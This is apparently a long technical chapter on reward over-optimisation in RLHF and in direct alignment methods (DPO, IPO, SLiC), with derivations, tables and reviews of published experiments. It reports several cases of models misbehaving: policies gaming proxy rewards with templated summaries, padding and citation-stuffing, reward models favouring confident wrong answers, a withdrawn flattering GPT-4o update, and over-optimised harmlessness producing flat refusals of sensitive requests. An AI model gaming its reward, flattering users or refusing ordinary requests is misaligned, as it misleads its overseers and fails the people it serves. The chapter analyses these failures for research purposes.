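Stiennon and colleagues had people judge increasingly optimised policies two years before the gold-model study. They used PPO to train policies to summarise Reddit posts and varied the KL penalty, so some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation led labellers to choose the policy's summaries more often. As optimisation increased, their preference for these summaries fell below the reward model's prediction and then dropped, until the reward model was anti-correlated with their choices.

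The paper includes samples from a policy 250 nats from its starting point. With the same reward model, penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. Halving the weight from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the distance by five. Exact tilting with normally distributed rewards would have multiplied it by four, because the distance is then $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward.

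One of the over-optimised summaries, about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight published samples contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and a request with "pls". The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about, but the policy has collapsed onto a single template.

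A test of the project's final reward models suggests where the requests came from. The team took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to each. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 25% of the time. Many other Reddit posts do ask for advice, so a closing question often belongs in their summaries. The smaller model seems to have learned to reward the question whether or not it belongs.

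The reward model behind the declining curve was an earlier version, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, roughly three-quarters of the final number. Its training data also included little optimised text. The most heavily optimised summaries came from best-of-63 sampling, at 3.2 nats, so a policy at 250 nats was far outside the range it was trained on. The final data set added more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The curve therefore doesn't show how far a policy could safely move against the final reward models.

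Those reward models worked well at the distances the team chose for its main policies. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries, at 18 nats, to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries, at 14 nats, about 70% of the time, or 65% after an adjustment for their greater length.

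Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the final reward model agreed with labellers on which of two summaries from the same policy was better. ROUGE, in the last column, is a standard automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

| Source of the summaries | Two labellers agree | Labeller and 6.7B reward model agree | Labeller and ROUGE agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised policy | 69% | 71% | 58% |
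| 6.7B supervised policy | 71% | 70% | 57% |
| 6.7B policy after PPO | 60% | 62% | 50% |

After optimisation, the reward model agreed with labellers less often, but labellers also agreed with one another less often. The simplest explanation is that the summaries had become harder to tell apart. At 14 nats, the reward model still predicted one labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did, although the 60% figure has a standard error of 6 points. ROUGE's agreement with labellers had fallen to chance.

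The team also had people judge the results of optimising directly against ROUGE, using best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples (a KL divergence of about 6.6 nats by the usual formula). Labellers' preference peaked sooner for ROUGE than for any of the three reward models tested, and at a substantially lower level. Over-optimisation therefore isn't limited to learned rewards, which can withstand more optimisation than a hand-written measure.

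Detecting a collapse from human judgements takes far fewer comparisons than locating a peak. Suppose that one policy wins 61% of its comparisons and another wins 58%. Labellers would have to judge about 2,100 pairs for each policy to make that difference twice its standard error. A curve with ten points would need 21,000 judgements, a third of the number in the project's whole data set.

### Two reward models from one set of labels

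Another check requires fewer resources but still starts from human choices. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used comparisons that crowdworkers made while talking to models built by the AI company Anthropic. They split the comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored the policies' responses with the second.

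The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the other reward model did. This happened at every policy size tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The KL penalty can't have constrained these policies much. Its weight was 0.001 and the KL divergence was usually below 100 nats, so it rarely subtracted more than 0.1 from the reward.

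The second reward model can detect errors that the first learned from its own half of the data. Like the second reward model in the WebGPT project, it can't detect errors that both models share, and Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive for this reason. A gap between the scores is good evidence that the policy is exploiting its reward model, but agreement would not rule this out. The gap also doesn't show that the responses got worse, because the second score can be lower than the first and still be rising.

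When the team trained policies against smaller reward models, the policies eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one. This matches the gold-model result that larger proxies withstand more optimisation, though here the labels came from people.

For their final models, Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training. The policy improved significantly, but by much less than the reward model predicted. They give three possible reasons:

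- In the human test, the competing policies wrote every reply in a conversation. The reward model scored only one reply, at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, so the two measured different things.
- Score differences may not add up as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.
- The reward model may overrate the responses that the policy has learned to give.

Only the last of these is over-optimisation. When the team separated the effects, the difference in conversations accounted for a significant part of the gap. A human rating below the prediction is therefore weaker evidence of over-optimisation when people and the reward model judge different responses.

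### What a straight line in √KL says about quality

Bai and colleagues explain their roughly linear relation between proxy reward and $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ with a series expansion. Written out, suppose that training multiplies each reference probability by $1 + \varepsilon g(y)$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and $g$ averages zero under the reference policy. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}(g), \qquad \text{gain in reward} = \varepsilon\, \text{Cov}(g, r).$$

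The distance is quadratic in $\varepsilon$ and the gain is linear. Eliminating $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\text{gain in reward} \approx \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy and $\rho$ is the correlation between $g$ and the reward. If training changes probabilities exactly in line with reward, $\rho = 1$ and the gain equals the ceiling for normally distributed rewards. Bai and colleagues had guessed that the linear relation might be an upper bound, and the later proofs of that ceiling support the guess for rewards with light tails.

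They also took the straight line as a sign that training makes only small changes to the policy. This doesn't follow, because exact tilting gives a straight line at any distance when rewards are normally distributed. The line also doesn't show that quality is improving. The same derivation applies to true quality, with its own standard deviation and correlation with $g$. If that correlation were zero or negative, the proxy reward would still rise along the same line.

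### What labellers approve and what they would want

As with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball, labellers can approve of responses that they would reject if they knew more. Suppose that they accept every correct answer and also a share $m$ of wrong ones. If a policy is right with probability $a$, its approval rate is

$$a + (1-a)\,m.$$

If a policy is right 60% of the time, and labellers accept all of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 70%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that labellers accept half of them, approval rises to 80% with no change in accuracy. Approval would also be 80% if accuracy fell to 50% and labellers accepted 60% of the wrong answers.

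A gold-model experiment in effect sets $m$ to zero, so it misses the problem, and a curve scored by human judges can miss it too. Judges who have the same knowledge and the same few minutes as the labellers will accept the same wrong answers.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing. The other was a fluent account of the Electoral College that wrongly gave the number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The reward models strongly preferred the second reply. They made confident mistakes on three comparisons in this test, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

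The team points out that the reward models had been trained only on text written by language models, so an unfamiliar style may have caused the mistakes. The example therefore doesn't prove that crowdworkers would also have chosen wrongly, though someone who didn't know the number of electors could easily have done so.

Labellers can also be asked to judge something other than what the developers want. To collect data on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke the model and then pick the *more harmful* of two responses. These choices taught the reward model what to avoid but gave it few examples of good replies to harmful requests, so a flat refusal was enough for a high score. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

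Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimising harmlessness while under-optimising helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still within the usual range. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped, because a refusal is hard to improve on when responses are judged only on which is less harmful.

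Measuring the gap between labels and informed judgement requires someone with more time or knowledge to judge the same examples again. Stiennon and colleagues did this throughout their project. On part of their data, using the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority vote removes individual slips, but not mistakes that most labellers make.

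Checking the labellers' judgments can also support them. On news articles, they preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written reference summary, which surprised the researchers. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, where this preference was strongest. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already read the headline. The researchers concluded that the labellers' choices were reasonable and that the references were a poor standard.

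The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 suggests that the gap matters in deployed products. According to Lambert's summary, test users had preferred the new version, so a curve based on their choices would have shown an improvement. The case is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI blamed the reward signal from users' clicks, which is plausible because a click records whether an answer pleased someone at that moment. But the withdrawal reversed every change in the update at once, so it can't isolate the signal's effect. It is also unclear from the episode whether the model peaked in quality and then declined during training, or whether the new mix of rewards favoured flattery from the first step.

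### Legal questions with known answers

Tasks with known answers avoid the problem of persuasive mistakes. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions and then checked its answers. Their proxy was not a reward model learned from preferences. It was a formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words:

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde c + 0.7\,\tilde l + 0.3\,\tilde w.$$

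Each term measures how many standard deviations a response is above or below the original model's average for that feature, up to a limit of 3. The formula does not depend on whether the response gives an answer or whether that answer is right.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value function with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt, here eight. Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on 320 questions that it had not seen in training:

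| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those formatted | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

After training, the model had mostly stopped giving an answer. When it did give one, it was right at least as often as before, but this is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, accuracy among the formatted answers fell from 54% to 20%, but the model gave only five such answers after training. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model's legal reasoning got better or worse.

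The token limit may partly explain the missing answers. The model was prompted to put its answer on the last line, but the software cut off every response at 256 tokens. The proxy reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit, and responses in the second half of training averaged 250 tokens. The model may have learned to avoid giving an answer, or it may have run out of space before reaching one. Sahoo and Shenk say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two, but leave this to future work. Either way, the policy was producing what the proxy rewarded. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 even when it was correct, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0.

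Whether the collapse is visible depends on how missing answers are scored. Plain accuracy, which counts a missing answer as a failure, fell by 43 points. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "true reward" of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. By this measure, the figures in the table correspond to a fall from 0.10 to about 0.03. The change looks small because the original model was close to guessing, so its answers scored little better on average than no answer.

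The study gives only limited evidence about the shape of the curve. It reports KL distance at three checkpoints, all in the first tenth of a single training run:

| Training step | KL distance as reported | Accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | 33.3% |

Accuracy falls from the first of these points to the last, without the initial rise that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. There is no reason to expect a rise when the proxy ignores correctness.

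The reported distances also can't be KL divergences over whole responses unless much of the fall in accuracy is chance. By Pinsker's inequality, two policies at KL distance $D$ can differ in the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. This limits the difference from the reference policy to 2 percentage points at step 15 and 6 at step 45, so the true accuracies at those two steps could differ by at most about 8 points. The measured difference is 17 points. If the distances are averages per token, a 140-token response at step 45 would be about 1 nat from the reference policy, which is far enough to allow a fall of this size.

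## Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their policies still tend to improve at first and then get worse as they move away from the reference policy.

### The policy as its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty, which tilts the reference policy by the exponential of the scaled reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

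$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

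$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy being trained, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$. For each pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

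Minimising this loss fits a reward model whose score is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the implicit reward. Training needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the responses in the data set. PPO also needs a reward model, a value function and new responses generated throughout training.

Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. Then $h = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy gives the label a probability of only 53%. For that probability to reach 75%, $h$ must be about 11 nats, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the policy to move far from its starting point.

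*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO has the same best policy as RLHF with a fitted Bradley–Terry reward model. This holds even if real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the best fit has finite scores. DPO therefore shares that method's distortions, such as ranking responses by Borda count.

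### Certain labels and finite targets

The condition that scores are finite often fails because most pairs have only one label. As in any Bradley–Terry fit to one-sided choices, the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as $h$ grows. If two responses start with equal probability and the label always favours the first, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives the first response every time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

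With a separate reward model, early stopping or a penalty on large weights keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO lacks this protection because it does not train a separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of a Bradley–Terry reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always carries some weight. The resulting loss is

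$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the penalty weight. Later work usually writes the loss as $(\beta h - 1)^2$, which has the same minimum when $\beta = 2\tau$. The loss pulls $h$ towards $1/\beta$ and increases if $h$ goes past it. In the example with two responses, the best policy gives the first one 62% of the time when $\beta = 2$ and 99.3% of the time when $\beta = 0.2$.

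A third method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), uses a hinge loss. It originally ranked responses by their similarity to a reference text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted it to human preferences, with the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \delta - \log\pi(y_w \mid x) + \log\pi(y_l \mid x)\bigr) - \lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x).$$

The first term has no gradient once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a margin $\delta$. The second term trains the policy to imitate a target response, which keeps the policy near its starting point without requiring a copy of the reference policy. Later comparisons often use $\max(0, 1 - \beta h)$ instead, which measures both responses relative to the reference policy and omits the imitation term.

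The three losses respond differently to how certain the labels are. For a single pair with many labels, minimising each average loss gives these values of $\beta h$:

| Share of labels for the first response | DPO | IPO | SLiC (later form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | No finite value | 1 | 1 or more |

IPO's target is finite but can still be large, such as 20 nats at $\beta = 0.05$. It can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a fixed margin to the reference policy's log-odds. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 30 nats, a policy that meets the 20-nat target has zero loss but still favours that response by 10 nats.

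### The hump in win rate

In the first tests of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. DPO earned more gold reward than PPO at the same KL distance, even when they trained PPO directly on the gold reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, chose DPO's output over the reference summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time.

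Rafailov and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when asked to consider conciseness as well as quality, and 47% when asked only about the important information. The wording of the prompt could therefore change which method appeared to win. On a dialogue task, DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training, and they asked whether this was over-optimisation.

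Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic answer in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each size, they tried DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 combinations. They used a GPT-4 model to compare the policies' summaries with those in the data set on 256 held-out posts, and measured KL distance at several points in training.

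For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. With small $\beta$, most policies reached their best win rate after about a quarter of one pass through the data, or some 23,000 comparisons, and then their win rate fell as the distance kept growing. Repeated training on the same pairs can't explain the decline, because it began before the policy had been trained on any pair twice.

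A win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints is weak evidence by itself. The same shape appearing across methods and model sizes is stronger evidence. People provided the labels but did not judge the quality of the summaries, so these results don't show at what distance people would have started to prefer the summaries less.

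The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy, performed worst and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO its performance hardly declined. These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size had little effect on where the gold reward peaked. They kept the proxy reward model fixed, whereas in a direct alignment algorithm a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

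IPO resisted over-optimisation better than DPO and SLiC, but it also stayed closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$, so part of its advantage may come from optimising less. All three methods moved further from the reference policy when $\beta$ was smaller. This was true even of DPO, whose optimal policy doesn't depend on $\beta$ when the preference labels are certain, because real training stops long before it reaches that optimum.

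Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the results, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL distance, but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL distance. The quadratic in $d$ has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, so the results don't favour either of their formulas over the other. Taken literally, both formulas also give a win rate of zero at $d = 0$, whereas the starting policy would already win some comparisons.

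### Later measurements

The decline also appeared when Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b, a Google model, with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Other groups have since reported it in further settings:

- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model on Reddit summaries for up to four passes. By the second pass, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to those of the untrained model well under half the time, so training had made the model worse than no training at all.
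- *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) measured win rates with a gold reward model instead of GPT-4. At $\beta = 0.01$, most existing methods still over-optimised, including several with extra regularisation. The paper's own method, which reweights the training pairs, avoided the decline and stayed much closer to the reference policy.

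Of the reweighting settings the second study tested, the one with the highest win rate, about 92%, also moved the policy furthest, so a short distance is not a goal in itself.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes curves that rise and then fall as common to direct alignment algorithms, but cites earlier work for this. The new experiments support this pattern more than any particular formula for it.

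### What the loss leaves free

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to responses that are missing from the data. The loss depends only on $h$, the gap between two responses, and any number of policies have the same gap. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses and that the data compare only the first two:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | $h$ | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
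| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy P | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Policy Q | 6% | 2% | 92% | 1.10 | 1.23 |

DPO, IPO and the later form of SLiC all give P and Q the same loss. If the unseen response is poor, Q is a terrible policy, but nothing in the data shows this. IPO's finite target doesn't help, because it fixes only the gap and not the probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also acknowledge the problem in an appendix, noting that their proof that IPO has a single best policy requires data that cover every response the reference policy can give.

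In Rafailov and colleagues' example, one annotator prefers the first response and another prefers the second. They suggest that such conflicting labels are one way to meet a condition of their proof that is otherwise hard to satisfy. The table shows that no conflict is needed, because multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor never changes the gap.

PPO can also learn to favour poor unseen responses, since its reward model may overrate them. But PPO draws responses from the current policy, so its KL penalty reflects any drift towards unseen text. DPO's KL penalty is only implicit. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, it holds at the ideal solution but doesn't constrain the policy during training. They also cite a theorem by Song and colleagues that, to guarantee the best policy, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover the responses of every policy they might reach,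 while online reinforcement learning needs only data that cover the best policy's responses.

Even if many policies share the same loss, training may not choose a bad one. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem where they could compute the probability of every possible sequence. They trained a small recurrent network on three example sequences and then on a single preference between two of them. With all three losses, the network often moved a large share of its probability to a few sequences it had never seen in training. The results varied considerably between repeated DPO runs, as expected if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes. The team used a single preference to exaggerate the problem, so the experiment doesn't show how severe it is with 92,000 preferences.

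An appendix suggests why a small $\beta$ makes this worse. If we treat each token as a separate decision, the value of a partial response depends on the values of all possible next tokens, including those missing from the data. It is a kind of average,

$$V = \beta \log \sum_i \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{q_i/\beta},$$

where $q_i$ is the value of continuing with token $i$. For large $\beta$ this is close to the ordinary average, and for small $\beta$ it is close to the maximum. Suppose there are 100 equally likely tokens, 99 with a value of 0 and one unseen token that the model wrongly values at 1. Then $V$ is 0.02 at $\beta = 1$, 0.54 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.95 at $\beta = 0.01$. One overrated token can therefore determine the value of everything that leads up to it.

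### When preferred responses become less likely

In policy Q, the probability of the chosen response fell from 40% to 6% even though training was meant to favour it. Similar falls are common in practice. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows one in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's data. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses could fall while the gap between them widened, and the lost probability went to outputs that the model already favoured. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory that probability can move to other responses that were already likely.

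The logarithm in the loss is one reason. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that it gives changes to the rejected response's probability a disproportionate effect. If both responses have a probability of 2%, raising the chosen response to 3% widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.41 nats, while lowering the rejected response to 1% widens it by 0.69. Lowering the rejected response's probability therefore reduces the loss more than raising the chosen response's by the same amount, and the probability removed need not go to the chosen response.

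Interference between training pairs is another possible cause. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used 64 prompts to compare updates on single pairs with updates on many pairs at once. One step on a single pair made the chosen response and others similar in meaning more likely, made the rejected response less likely, and hardly affected unrelated text. With many pairs, the effects on similar responses overlapped, so an update that made one rejected response less likely could do the same to a similar chosen response elsewhere in the data.

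The probability of preferred responses can fall without any damage to the policy. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on these responses before running DPO, so the responses resemble samples from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over such samples is minus the KL divergence of the reference policy from the new one. The average therefore can't be positive, and it must fall below zero as soon as the policy changes. In the earlier example, where a policy goes from giving a long response half the time to 90% of the time, the average is −0.51 nats, even if the long response is always better.

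This argument depends on how closely the preferred responses match the reference policy. If they are instead the better of two draws from that policy, 75% of them will be long in this example, and the average is slightly positive, at 0.04 nats. A large fall on such data would be harder to dismiss.

Rafailov and colleagues plotted the summaries' win rate against how far the probability of the preferred responses had fallen. As before, the win rate rose and then declined as the fall grew larger. Preventing any fall could therefore also prevent the summaries from improving.

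### Loss, accuracy and length

A developer running DPO can easily track the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither measure was strongly related to win rate. Accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. The correlation was weakly positive for IPO, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates, and it disappeared among IPO models of the same size.

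Policies P and Q show how this can happen, since they have the same loss and the same accuracy. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes the general point that a change will lower both the DPO loss and the win rate if it improves the ranking of two responses in the data but shifts probability to poor responses outside the data. As with a separate reward model, held-out pairs don't reveal the shift, so developers have to judge the policy's own responses to choose a checkpoint.

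The shift can show up in length. Zhao and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they trained SLiC directly on human comparisons of summaries that other models had written. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Summaries from the best checkpoint, which they chose with a separate ranking model, averaged 41 words, compared with 24 before this training and 27 for the human-written references. Training was stable when they instead sampled summaries from their own starting model and had a learned model rank them, although the trained model's summaries still averaged about 38 words.

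Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by response length. For each model and checkpoint, they fitted a straight line that predicted a response's log-ratio from its number of tokens. Length explained far more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and more for policies held close to the reference policy than for those allowed to move further from it. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when its capacity or its room to move is limited.

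Some of this correlation would exist even without a preference for length. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. On the policy's own responses, each token adds a non-negative amount on average, so longer responses tend to have larger totals. How the correlation differs between models is therefore more informative than its level.

Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the DPO training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but this did not remove over-optimisation. The win rate still rose and then fell with KL distance, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. Direct alignment algorithms can therefore over-optimise other features besides length.

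## Choosing how far to optimise

A developer who optimises against a reward model has to decide when to stop, usually without access to a gold reward. The best stopping point depends on how much the reward model has learned from its comparisons, how the training algorithm limits the policy's movement, and whether the developer can collect new comparisons during training.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

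Aouad and colleagues propose a law that links the stopping point to the amount of preference data. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move up to $K$ nats from the reference policy, the largest attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, the policy could improve by moving further. If $\log M$ is smaller, only more comparisons would help.

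The law comes from a simplified model of preference learning. There is a fixed stock of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Somebody compares $M$ pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards, and the policy then uses the labels to pick a suitable response. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over the reference policy is at most

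$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the usual ceiling for normally distributed rewards, applied here to true quality. The other part depends on the number of responses compared. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, and the policy has no information about any others, so choosing a response outside the set gains nothing on average. Of the $2M$, about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Even if the labels identified the best of these, its expected reward would be only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average, because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

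If every response suits every prompt, the gain is at most $4.9\sigma$ with 100,000 comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ with a million, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only 9%.

The proof also gives a method that comes close to the ceiling. With 100,000 comparisons, people could rank 447 responses by comparing every pair. The policy could then pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. Since $\log 447$ is about half of $\log 200{,}000$, the ceiling is about $\sqrt{2}$ times what this method achieves. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form of the law, because each response appears in hundreds of comparisons and the errors average out.

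### What the law implies for the KL budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting $K$ close to $\log(pM)$. Stopping much sooner misses gains that the data could support, and going much further gains nothing more from the data.

The recommendation is hard to apply directly because nobody knows $p$, how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. With 100,000 comparisons, the suggested budget is 11.5 nats if $p = 1$ and 4.6 nats if $p = 0.001$. The law is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats to the budget, so a team that found its best policy at 8 nats with 50,000 comparisons could start its search near 10.3 nats with 500,000.

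The theorem doesn't predict that quality falls beyond the budget, although the paper warns of over-optimisation there. The proof uses a proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the labels. Any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true reward, so with further optimisation quality would level off. Optimising against a real reward model can make a policy worse because the model's scores aren't accurate expectations of true reward, especially for unfamiliar responses.

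### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from the public Chatbot Arena data and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The gold model labelled 300 separate pairs of responses per prompt. The team increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

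They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n with each proxy, up to $n = 8{,}192$, or about 8 nats. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward at any $n$ and fitted $a + b f(M)$ to these peaks. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noise-free labels, the fit explained 99.2% of the variation with $f = \sqrt{\log M}$, 80.3% with $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% with $M$. Gains from more data therefore shrink much faster than a square root would imply.

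The data can't separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from plain $\log M$ for this proxy:

| Proxy size | Labels | Optimisation | Variation explained by $\sqrt{\log M}$ | By $\log M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| 4B | Noise-free | Exponential tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% |

The difference was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, where it favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If we match them at those endpoints, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice between them would matter mainly for extrapolating to far larger data sets.

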